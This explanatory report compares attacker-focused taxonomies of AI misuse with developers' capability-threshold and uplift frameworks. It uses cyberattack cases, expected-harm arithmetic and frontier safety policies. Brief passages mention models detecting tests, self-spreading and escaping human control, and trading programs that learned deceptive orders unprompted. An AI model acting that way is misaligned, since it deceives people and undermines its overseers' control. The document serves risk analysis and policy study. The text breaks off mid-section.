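# From Attackers and Attacks to Capability Thresholds and Uplift: Two Ways of Assessing AI Misuse

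## The two approaches and the parts of misuse risk

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into computers or help make a weapon. Analysts have assessed this risk in two main ways. In the actor-and-attack framing, they start from the attackers and ask who might do harm, whom they would target and by what means. Much of the work on AI misuse before large language models (the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots) used this framing. In the capability-and-uplift framing, they start from a particular AI model and ask what it can do and how much it adds to what an attacker could already achieve. The companies that build the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, have mainly used this framing since late 2023, when the first of them published frontier AI frameworks, their policies for assessing and managing severe risks.

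Cyberattacks on small firms are a useful case for comparing the two approaches. Guardz, which sells security software to small and midsize businesses, studied data from such businesses between September 2025 and February 2026. Channel Dive reported that Guardz found attackers exploiting the same gaps as before, such as weak controls and badly configured systems, but using AI to do so faster and on a larger scale.

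Amazon's security team traced one attacker who worked this way, a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker of low to medium skill who probably wanted money and relied on at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that had no second login check. AWS doesn't break down the victims by size, though some of the devices may have belonged to contractors that run other companies' networks, a common arrangement among small firms.

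An analyst using the actor-and-attack framing would first examine the hacker's motive and choice of victims. The motive seems to have been money, since the targeting was indiscriminate. The hacker chose victims with weak defenses, and moved on to an easier target after encountering a well-defended network. The analyst can then ask how many others share the motive, which firms are exposed to them, and what might deter them.

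An analyst using the capability-and-uplift approach would ask whether the hacker could have managed without the AI, and whether an older model or an ordinary search engine would have worked as well. AWS's evidence is mixed. The volume of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team, so the AI services clearly extended what the hacker could do. But the hacker could not repair failed attacks or improvise when a network differed from the plan, and got almost nowhere beyond the simplest routes. A developer can learn a good deal from this about what its model contributes, but much less about how many other people will try the same thing next month.

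### Basic terms

A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. Analysts describe threat actors by skill, resources and motive, but official definitions differ in which of these they include. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of *threat actor*. One is "An individual or a group posing a threat", and another adds that the actor has the capability to do harm. Neither mentions motive. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attacker by motive, as a party who "acts with malicious intent". *Intent* is what the actor means to bring about. It is useful to separate intent from skill because many people have one without the other.

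The *target* is the person, organisation or system that the actor means to harm. The *attack vector* is the route or method by which the attack reaches the target, such as a phishing email written to trick one particular person or, in the Amazon case, a guessable password. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses actor, target and vector as the dimensions that best distinguish one kind of cyberattack from another. It drops intent as a separate dimension because an analyst can usually infer it from the actor and the vector. In one of its nine scenarios, which is close to the case here, attackers in the middle of a five-step skill scale use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a small enterprise.

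*Capability* means what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Examples include finding a flaw in a program and writing a fluent email in a language the sender doesn't speak. Most capabilities of this sort are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) observes that both attackers and defenders can use software that searches for vulnerabilities.

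*Uplift* is the change in a person's ability to complete a harmful task when they gain access to a model in addition to the tools they already have. Measuring it requires a *baseline*, which is the tools and knowledge the analyst assumes are available without the model. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which attackers have no AI or get almost no benefit from it. A different baseline can change the answer a lot. For example, the hacker in the Amazon case used two commercial AI services. The uplift from both together was probably large compared with having no AI at all, but the uplift from one may have been small if the baseline already included the other.

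A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, defines it as the level at which a model could enable extreme harm if its developer released it without further protection. *Safeguards* are a developer's measures to limit misuse. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring what people do with it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Refusals and filters make a capability harder for an attacker to access, but they don't remove it.

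### Expected harm as a product

A simple identity helps keep the parts of the problem separate. It is an explanatory aid, not a formula from any developer's framework.

*Expected yearly harm = number of potential attackers × share who attempt an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

"Expected" means the average over many years. Potential attackers are the people and groups who could make a serious attempt. For simplicity, each one who tries does so once a year. Murray and colleagues build their risk models from four very similar factors. The main difference is that they estimate attempts per attacker, so one group can attack many times.

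Work in the actor-and-attack framing mostly concerns the number of potential attackers and the share who attempt an attack. It also concerns damage, which depends on whom the attacker targets. The analyst makes a general assumption about what AI will soon make cheap or easy, and doesn't measure how much any particular model adds to the chance of success.

Work in the capability-and-uplift framing mostly informs estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds. It can also inform estimates of the number of potential attackers, because a model that lets novices do skilled work increases that number. The share who attempt, the state of defences and the damage per success usually stay fixed, because a tester who sets someone a task has already decided that the attempt takes place, and there is normally no defender responding to it. Murray and colleagues object to relying on capability thresholds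 partly because a benchmark score (a model's result on a standard set of tasks) leaves out how attackers behave and whom they attack, and the harm in the world depends on both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 potential attackers could break into small firms, 1% of them try in a given year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. That makes 20 attempts, one success and $10 million of expected harm a year. Then a developer releases a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success. The changes in the table are cumulative from top to bottom.

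| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 20 | 5% | 1 | $10m | $10m |
| The model doubles the chance of success | 20 | 10% | 2 | $10m | $20m |
| Attempts also triple | 60 | 10% | 6 | $10m | $60m |
| Defenders cut the chance of success to 4% | 60 | 4% | 2.4 | $10m | $24m |
| Faster recovery halves the damage | 60 | 4% | 2.4 | $5m | $12m |

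Testing the model on the day of its release would have shown only that it doubles an attacker's chance of success. That initial uplift is the same in every situation after the first, yet expected harm ranges from $12 million to $60 million. Most of that range comes from factors that no test of the model could reveal. Whether attempts triple depends on how many people want money badly enough to steal it, how much they fear arrest, and whether they hear that the method works.

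Defenders in this example reduce attackers' chance of success to 4%, below the 5% it was before the model existed. Expected harm is still more than twice what it was, because three times as many attackers are trying. An analyst who watched only the success rate would conclude that things had improved. Conversely, an analyst who had carefully counted the 2,000 potential attackers and studied their motives, but never looked at the model, would have had no reason to expect the first doubling.

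The multiplication is cruder than it looks because it uses averages, and the people a new tool draws in may well be less skilled than existing attackers. If the 20 original attempts succeed 10% of the time and the 40 new ones only 5%, there are four expected successes and the harm is $40 million, not $60 million. The factors also affect one another, since a better chance of success gives people more reason to try. And a yearly average doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. An average of $10 million a year could mean a $10 million theft every year or a $1 billion disaster once a century. Developers wrote their frontier AI frameworks with disasters in mind, and the Frontier Model Forum puts the economic scale at tens of billions of dollars, far beyond a break-in at one small firm.

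Real data are rarely broken down by the four factors. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, a month of heavy AI-assisted hacking. Most had seen sharp rises in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. The number of breaches depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed, so a rise in breaches doesn't show which of these changed. Experts in the survey attribute the rise to AI tools that carry out long operations almost unaided, and such tools could plausibly increase all three.

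The count also doesn't measure how much harm was done. The security firm Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than in October 2025, but the number of severe ones stayed level, which suggests the growth was mostly in smaller intrusions. Two other firms, Sophos and Huntress, had flat counts. Damage may have increased for another reason, which is that a firm that can't find help probably loses more from the same break-in. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacked firms recover, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

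### Where the two framings mix

The two approaches differ in emphasis, and real documents mix them. The 2018 work by Brundage and colleagues, which sorts threats by the kind of security they endanger, begins with a discussion of what AI systems can do, while developers' frameworks discuss attackers throughout. Threat modelling maps the paths from an actor with access to a model to a particular harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an analyst may start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start with a capability and ask who might misuse it, and the Forum recommends doing both. The resulting scenarios specify whether the actor is a novice or an expert. When developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, they are also supposed to weigh societal resilience, which is society's ability to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover from it.

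Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has combined both approaches in a single risk score. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

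They add these parts together, whereas security analysts have traditionally multiplied threat, vulnerability and impact. When factors are multiplied, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero, which is a problem for a company that wants to catch misuse early. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding tool, accidentally produces a working program that could spread from computer to computer. Because the user has no malicious intent, a multiplied score would be zero, even though the model has supplied something dangerous. An added score would still flag the account. They acknowledge that the added score ranks how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The four-factor identity does estimate harm, but it would miss this user, because someone with no intention of attacking adds nothing to the share who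 attempt an attack.

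## How taxonomies of attackers and attacks worked

In 2018 analysts had almost no real cases like the 832 that Anthropic later scored. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, although security researchers had shown that such attacks were possible. They also warned that a successful attack might leave no sign of whether a person or a machine had carried it out. So they inferred what attackers would probably do with AI from its general properties.

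Brundage and colleagues' work grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors admit that they still disagreed about a good deal. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They also limited the work to deliberate harm, in which a person or organisation uses an AI system, or tampers with someone else's, to undermine the security of others. This excludes accidents, mass unemployment, and races in which competing developers neglect safety. They thought those threats were urgent too, but leaving them out means that every threat in the scheme involves an attacker.

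### From the properties of AI to changes in threats

The scheme starts with six properties of AI that matter for security. AI is dual-use, and so are many of the tasks that people want to automate, which is why Brundage and colleagues doubt that researchers can simply avoid work that helps attackers. A drone that delivers parcels may differ very little from one that delivers explosives. AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable. An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and a scalable one can do the task many more times if given more computing power or copied. Once built, a face recognition program can watch a thousand cameras for much less than the wages of a thousand guards.

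AI systems can exceed human ability, as they had already done in chess and Go. They can make attackers more anonymous and more psychologically distant from their victims, since someone who hands a task to a machine no longer has to be present or watch. Advances in AI spread rapidly because software and scientific papers are much easier to get than hardware. In 2018, other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or make a self-driving car misread a stop sign by altering a few pixels in the image, a change too small for a person to notice.

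Brundage and colleagues expect these properties to lead to three changes unless defences improve. Their main example is spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. Doing it by hand takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to choose a valuable target, find out who the target's friends and colleagues are, and write a message that one of them could plausibly have sent.

| Change | Properties behind it | Effect on spear phishing |
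|---|---|---|
| Existing threats expand | Efficiency, scalability, rapid spread, anonymity and distance | More people can do it, they can send more messages, and less valuable targets become worth the effort |
| New threats appear | Ability beyond the human level, weaknesses of AI systems | Attackers can add a copy of a colleague's voice, which few people could imitate unaided |
| The typical character of threats alters | All of these except rapid spread | A larger share of phishing is tailored, and it is harder to trace |

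The first change affects two factors in the four-factor identity. If software does the research and the writing, the number of potential attackers rises, and an attacker may not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues also expect a larger share of potential attackers to make an attempt, because people are less restrained when they feel safe from discovery and remote from their victims. Their evidence is that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, often develop post-traumatic stress. A machine that spared them from watching might remove a restraint. This is thin support for a claim about attackers in general, and the effect probably matters little for phishing, since someone who sends fraudulent emails is already far from the victim.

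The change in character follows from a trade-off that attackers have usually faced between reaching many people and fooling a high proportion of them. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), a review of academic work on how AI might help criminals, cites research in which personalised phishing succeeded four times as often as generic phishing. The other numbers in this table are invented.

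| Method | Messages a day | Success rate | Expected victims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Tailored by hand | 10 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Tailored by AI | 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 |

An attacker who tailors messages by hand finds one victim every 25 days, which is worthwhile only if the victim is rich or important. With AI, the attacker can send many messages without giving up quality. Here too the gain depends on the baseline, since an attacker with AI is four times as productive as one who sends generic messages and a thousand times as productive as one who writes each message by hand.

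Brundage and colleagues had some evidence that the trade-off was already weakening. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the link in the tweet. There was also demand for such systems. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a great deal of work if people did it by hand.

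### Three domains and their points of control

Brundage and colleagues next sort threats into three domains of security. Digital security concerns whether computer systems keep data secret, intact and available. Physical security concerns people and infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to make legitimate policy. For each domain, they describe the context (the state of attack and defence before AI was in wide use), then the change AI is likely to bring, and then the points of control, where somebody could step in.

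Spear phishing belongs mainly to the digital domain, where both defenders and attackers were short of skilled people. In one survey of decision-makers in eight countries, 82% reported a lack of cybersecurity skills, and attackers also had trouble finding and keeping skilled workers. Defenders already used AI to filter spam and detect malicious software. Brundage and colleagues expected that an attacker with a given level of skill and resources would become able to launch more attacks, on a larger scale and of more kinds.

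Brundage and colleagues list five points of control, none of which stops spear phishing on its own. Users can learn to spot clumsy messages, but most remained vulnerable even to simple attacks after years of warnings, and well-tailored messages are harder to spot. Governments can pass laws against spear phishing, but these are hard to enforce across borders. Punishing attackers requires tracing attacks to their source, which is notoriously difficult. Security companies sell many technical defences, though Brundage and colleagues found little solid analysis of which work best. Large providers look the most promising. A company that filters email for millions of people can learn from all of it, so attacks on some users help it protect the others. But attackers study these filters to get past them, and a break-in at a central provider does more damage.

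An appendix adds a point of control much closer to what developers do now. A company that keeps an AI system on its own computers and gives customers only remote access can forbid malicious use and limit how fast anyone uses the system. Brundage and colleagues thought such limits could make mass spear phishing less economical. They also saw risks in this arrangement. An attacker might be able to reconstruct the system by querying it, and some people at the workshop considered the concentration of power in a few AI companies the biggest threat of all.

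Brundage and colleagues assessed the physical domain as cheap robots were spreading. Owners in the United States had registered more than 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017, and armed groups such as the Islamic State had already carried out attacks with human-piloted drones. With more autonomous robots, one person could do more damage from farther away. Physical defences are expensive, so they mostly protect places such as airports and military bases, and Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders for a time. But this domain has points of control that software lacks. DJI sold about 70% of consumer drones, so a government could reach much of the market by setting standards for that one company. An attacker also needs explosives, which many states already control.

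In the political domain, unlike the others, the attacker is often a government. Authoritarian states already collected data on most of their citizens but found it too expensive to use well, and AI would make that surveillance cheaper. AI would also make it easier to forge video and to aim propaganda at the people most likely to believe it. Media platforms hold most of the points of control. While Brundage and colleagues were writing, Reddit users began posting deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, many of them pornographic. Reddit and other sites cracked down. That didn't end the practice, but Brundage and colleagues think it probably slowed the spread of the software, at least among less skilled users.

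Points of control are the most useful part of this scheme because they draw attention to email providers, drone makers, explosives regulators and web forums, all of which can reduce harm without any change to the AI model.

### Other ways to divide the problem

King and colleagues started with the areas of crime in Archbold, the standard handbook for criminal lawyers in the United Kingdom. In October 2017, they searched five databases for research that connected AI with each area. They found significant results for five areas: financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. They found none for nine others, including firearms, money laundering and motor vehicle offences. Within the five areas, they kept acts that were plausible with existing technology, were crimes under domestic law, and involved AI as an essential part.

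Brundage and colleagues treat spear phishing as a type of attack, whereas King and colleagues treat it as one step in bank fraud. In the first phase of the fraud, criminals use AI to gather personal data, either through tailored phishing or through fake social media profiles that befriend the victim. In past experiments, such profiles deceived 30% to 40% of users. In the second phase, criminals use the data, perhaps with a synthetic voice, to convince a bank that they are the customer. Defenders can therefore still stop the fraud at the bank, even after the phishing has succeeded.

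King and colleagues also ask who commits an AI crime, which can be unclear. In one simulated market, trading programs discovered by trial and error how to place false orders that misled other traders, though nobody had told them to. Criminal law normally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind. Here the program carried out the act, but there may have been no person who intended it. King and colleagues call this unplanned behaviour "emergence" and treat it as one of four problems that run across the areas of crime. The others are liability, the difficulty of monitoring, and AI's ability to influence people's minds, for instance by winning their trust. The trading example fits badly into any scheme that starts from an attacker's intent, including that of Brundage and colleagues.

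A literature review also has the same gaps as the literature it covers. King and colleagues found almost nothing on homicide or terrorism, and said both deserved attention.

A two-day workshop at University College London in February 2019 went further and ranked the threats. Its 31 delegates included 14 academics, ten people from public bodies such as the police and defence ministries, and seven from private companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead, three times as far as Brundage and colleagues. In six small groups, they rated possible crimes on four scales. *Harm* covered harm to victims and society. *Profit* covered whatever the criminal wanted to achieve, including terror. *Achievability* meant how feasible the crime was. *Defeatability* meant how hard the crime would be to prevent or detect, with higher scores for harder crimes.

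Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a separate grid for each scale. Each grid had seven columns, which held one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so only a few crimes could go at either extreme. This method, called Q-sorting, saves people from arguing over the exact order of unremarkable items in the middle. The delegates had to rate the crimes on each scale independently of the others. When they rated harm, for example, they assumed that the crime had succeeded, so that an unlikely crime would not look harmless.

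The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and rescaled each scale to have a mean of zero. They then combined the four scores for each crime:

*Severity = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)*

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely and damaging. Multiplying the sums, as in the four-factor identity, would not have worked, because a crime that was both unlikely and harmless would have had two negative sums and so a positive product.

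Six crimes formed the top group: fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Fake audio and video ranked first overall, and forged art and music ranked last. Tailored phishing was in the top group mainly because delegates thought it profitable, easy to carry out and hard to stop, though they rated its harm only slightly above average. *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), a news release about the results, counts 20 ways in which AI could help criminals, but the final ranking had 18.

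The ranking records informed opinion, and the organisers acknowledged its weaknesses. They had too few ratings to analyse disagreements between the groups in detail, weren't sure how to weigh the four scales against one another, and suspected that current news had influenced the delegates. Crimes with many victims also scored higher on the harm scale. AI-assisted stalking scored low because each stalker targets one person, however badly that person suffers. The organisers also counted profit as part of a crime's impact, although it probably mainly affects how many people attempt the crime.

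*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report by the security company Trend Micro, the UN's crime research institute UNICRI and the EU's police agency Europol, pays more attention to what criminals were already doing. It separates *uses*, in which criminals use AI as a tool, from *abuses*, in which they attack or trick somebody else's AI system. It also separates present cases, which are documented or researched, from future ones, which it presents as speculation based partly on discussions in criminal forums. Its present cases include a 2017 demonstration close to spear phishing. Researchers trained a system on years of data about email fraud against companies, and it could pick out likely victims and predict whether an attack would succeed.

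Deepfakes show the value of separating present misuse from future misuse. The London delegates had put fake audio and video at the top of their list, but Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found that criminals were not yet using deepfakes on a large scale. Of 15,000 deepfake videos that the firm Deeptrace found online in 2019, 96% were pornographic. There were a few serious frauds. In one, the chief of a British energy company transferred nearly £200,000 after a call in a synthetic copy of a superior's voice. The report suggests there weren't more because people usually expose a fake quickly, a convincing video took a lot of skill to make, and older methods of fraud were cheaper and worked better. The last reason compares deepfakes with a baseline, the methods criminals already had. The two findings are compatible because the delegates were looking up to 15 years ahead, but a high rank in such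 a list is little guide to what will happen next year.

None of these schemes dealt with a particular model. OpenAI came closer in 2019, when it assessed who might misuse GPT-2, an early text generator. During the London workshop, news broke that OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, and the delegates took this as a sign that AI-written fake news was achievable. OpenAI then released the model in stages, smaller versions first, and its reports on the release sorted malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with few skills and little money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. Those in the middle tier could program reasonably well and might build a product such as a spam tool. The highest tier was expert, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for states. The tiers helped OpenAI decide whom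 to watch for while it considered releasing a larger version, but they did not measure how much GPT-2 improved anyone's chances of success.

### What the schemes produced and what they lacked

Apart from OpenAI's tiers, these schemes mostly produced lists of concerns and advice for many institutions. Brundage and colleagues make four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and warn others when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public. Brundage and colleagues also discuss whether attackers or defenders would gain in the longer run, but they don't settle the question.

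The other works spread their advice just as widely. King and colleagues review proposals for lawmakers, programmers, market regulators and social media companies. UNICRI (2020) presented its joint report with Europol and Trend Micro as information for law enforcers, policymakers and other organisations. Its recommendations include using AI to fight crime and doing more research on defensive technology, according to Riehle's *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This breadth suits the problem, because many institutions can reduce the harm from phishing or forged video. But it leaves each of them with little idea of what to do first or what would happen if it did nothing.

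The categories also overlap, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their fictional scenarios, an attacker learns from an administrator's online profile that she likes model trains, sends her an infected brochure about them, and steals her password. Whoever buys the password can take over the security robot she manages. The scenario appears under digital security, but a hijacked robot could injure somebody, and if it guarded a ministry, the motive might be political. Entries on the London list overlap too, since a single fraud might involve both tailored phishing and a fake voice, which are listed separately. Overlap does little harm when the aim is to think of threats that others have missed, but it matters more when someone wants to add up the risk, because they can count the same attack twice.

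More seriously, none of the taxonomies includes a test for a particular model. The six properties describe AI in general. Suppose a developer in 2018 had trained two text generators, one that wrote clumsy English and one that wrote like a native speaker in 30 languages. Both would have been dual-use, efficient and scalable, so the scheme would have predicted an increase in spear phishing from either one. The developer would have learned which attack to worry about, but not whether the second model was too dangerous to release.

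The schemes also had no rule for when to act. The organisers of the London workshop came nearest when they suggested that money is best spent on countering crimes that would be very harmful but are fairly easy to defeat. That could help a government draw up a budget, but it wouldn't help a company decide whether to release a model. Brundage and colleagues considered an idea closer to the company's problem, pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would work out what might happen if a new capability became widely available and then decide how much to publish. But they left open which research should be assessed, whether it was too early to begin, and what would show that the time had come. They described their work as exploratory and deliberately avoided very specific proposals. They also had no documented attacks to learn from, so they would have had little basis for setting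 a threshold.

Brundage and colleagues described uplift without using the word. Under physical security, they list the possibility that AI will let low-skill people carry out attacks that used to require high skill. Under digital security, they likewise predict that more people will become capable of spear phishing. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also expected that AI sold as a service would lower the skill that criminals need. None of them measured the effect. ZeroFox's experiment showed that a machine could write tailored messages that people would click on, but measuring uplift would have required giving the system to one group of would-be attackers and comparing them with a similar group that had only its usual tools.

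Brundage and colleagues made two proposals that point towards such a measurement. The first is a diagram in which the skill needed to reproduce a capability falls as its inventors publish more about it, from a vague description to a trained model with tutorials. The diagram has no numbers, and they asked whether anyone could estimate the skill and computing power required at each level. The second is wider use of red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They proposed this partly to learn how much skill particular attacks take and how well those attacks work in practice.

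## Why developers turned to capabilities, and which harms dropped out

Most of the AI systems in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 scenarios did one job, such as recognising faces, steering a drone or writing tweets. By 2023 a single language model could write a phishing message, help program the malware attached to it, and answer questions about chemistry. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test such models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to train and release them. The older schemes lacked both a test for a particular model and a set point at which to act on the result. Five of the paper's 21 authors, including Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, had also worked on the 2018 study. The 21 also included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

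Shevlane and colleagues considered only extreme risks, which they defined as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or a serious decline in public debate. They listed nine dangerous capabilities. Five would help an attacker directly: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, and getting or building weapons. The other four were long-range planning, building new AI systems, detecting when a test is under way, and spreading to other computers. These would also help a model that had escaped human control. They left out skills useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet.

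"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. In terms of the four-factor identity, this rule replaces the share of people who attempt an attack with an assumption that somebody will. This caution is sensible for a product with millions of users, but it means that an attack nobody wants to carry out can count for as much as one that thousands of criminals want to attempt.

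Shortly before the proposal, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread and support themselves, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's ability to hack and to buy certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues turned these tests into a procedure that runs from before training until after release. They also warned that it would miss some risks, because harm depends partly on tools that other people release later and on how resilient society is.

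### Reasons for the change

The documents partly support the usual explanation, which is that a general-purpose model can serve countless attacks, so it is easier to list what the model can do than everything people might do with it. The Frontier Model Forum puts generality first among the features that make AI harder to assess than, say, nuclear power, which has one clear use. Shevlane and colleagues contrast their approach with the draft EU AI Act, which singled out high-risk applications, and argue that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a seemingly harmless application. But testers can't check every ability either, so developers still needed something like the older lists of attacks to decide, for example, that hacking was worth testing and poetry wasn't.

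Developers also turned to capabilities because they often don't know what they have built, a related reason that gets less attention. A language model can gain hacking ability as it learns to program, without anyone designing it in. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its results. A developer in 2023 therefore had to run experiments to find out what its own product could do, rather than infer threats from the general properties of AI, as an analyst could in 2018.

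Developers also turned to capabilities partly because they have more control over models than over attackers. A developer can delay training, withhold a model, limit access to it or guard its weights, but it can't reduce the number of people who want to rob a small firm. No framework gives this reason, so it is partly an inference. Shevlane and colleagues come closest to stating it when they leave out structural risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with politics, society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about risks that depend so heavily on things outside it. The argument is limited, since a company that runs a model on its own computers has some control over who uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, accepts as one safeguard giving access only to people who are unlikely to cause severe harm.

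The best-supported reason for the turn to capabilities is that developers needed a trigger. They have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how many attackers will try it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that engineers in older industries can estimate risk from records of past failures, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative. Developers can at least try to test a model's capabilities before release. The Forum also values "if-then" commitments (if a model can do this, then the developer must do that) because they let a company prepare for dangers that don't exist yet. Such commitments are also convenient for companies. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk.

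The fourth common explanation is that developers could follow the pattern of biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic loosely modelled its first policy on them. The precautions depend on the organism and the work, so a laboratory can choose them without estimating how many people want to steal a virus. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how the policy matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

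But the analogy explains the form of Anthropic's policy better than it explains the general change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted capability thresholds without Anthropic's levels, and the Frontier Model Forum also names nuclear energy, aviation and finance as models for the frameworks. Anthropic has kept its capability thresholds but moved away from tying them to levels. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it decided in March 2025 that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It now also considers a fixed list of controls for each future level too rigid.

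Finally, developers were worried about harm with no human attacker. An assessment that starts by identifying the attacker has no obvious place for a model that breaks into a computer on its own initiative, but a test of hacking ability is relevant whether a criminal or the model starts the attack. This worry probably contributed a good deal to the shift, since all three companies' frameworks now cover both misuse and loss of control.

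The first frameworks followed quickly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework came out on May 17, 2024, according to the company's list of versions. The same month, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that capability thresholds were among the elements they shared.

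### How developers choose which risks get a threshold

A frontier AI framework covers only a few of the harms that a developer worries about. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks are most useful where a model adds to the risk rather than merely replacing a search engine that works about as well. In these cases, the harm must also be severe and large in scale, with a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one, and it could come too fast for anyone to react or be impossible to reverse.

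OpenAI turned similar ideas into five conditions in April 2025, drawing partly on a framework by Meta. A risk has to meet all five to become a "Tracked Category", which brings regular testing and binding thresholds.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Nearest criterion of the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Credible path |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | None |
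| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severity and scale |
| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that actor | Added risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Speed and irreversibility |

The second condition, unlike the others, concerns the testers rather than the harm. Its effect is clearest for nuclear weapons, which most people consider a major danger. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories into "Research Categories", which it studies but which have no binding thresholds. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.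 OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons.

Which harms count also depends heavily on how severity is defined. Shevlane and colleagues had counted disruption of the political order as an extreme harm in its own right, but OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Much of what Brundage and colleagues placed under political security is therefore hard to classify as severe, however likely it is.

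### Four older harms under the five criteria

OpenAI has published decisions on only two of the following harms, automated hacking and persuasion. Its framework doesn't discuss voice-cloning fraud or state surveillance, so this report applies OpenAI's criteria to them.

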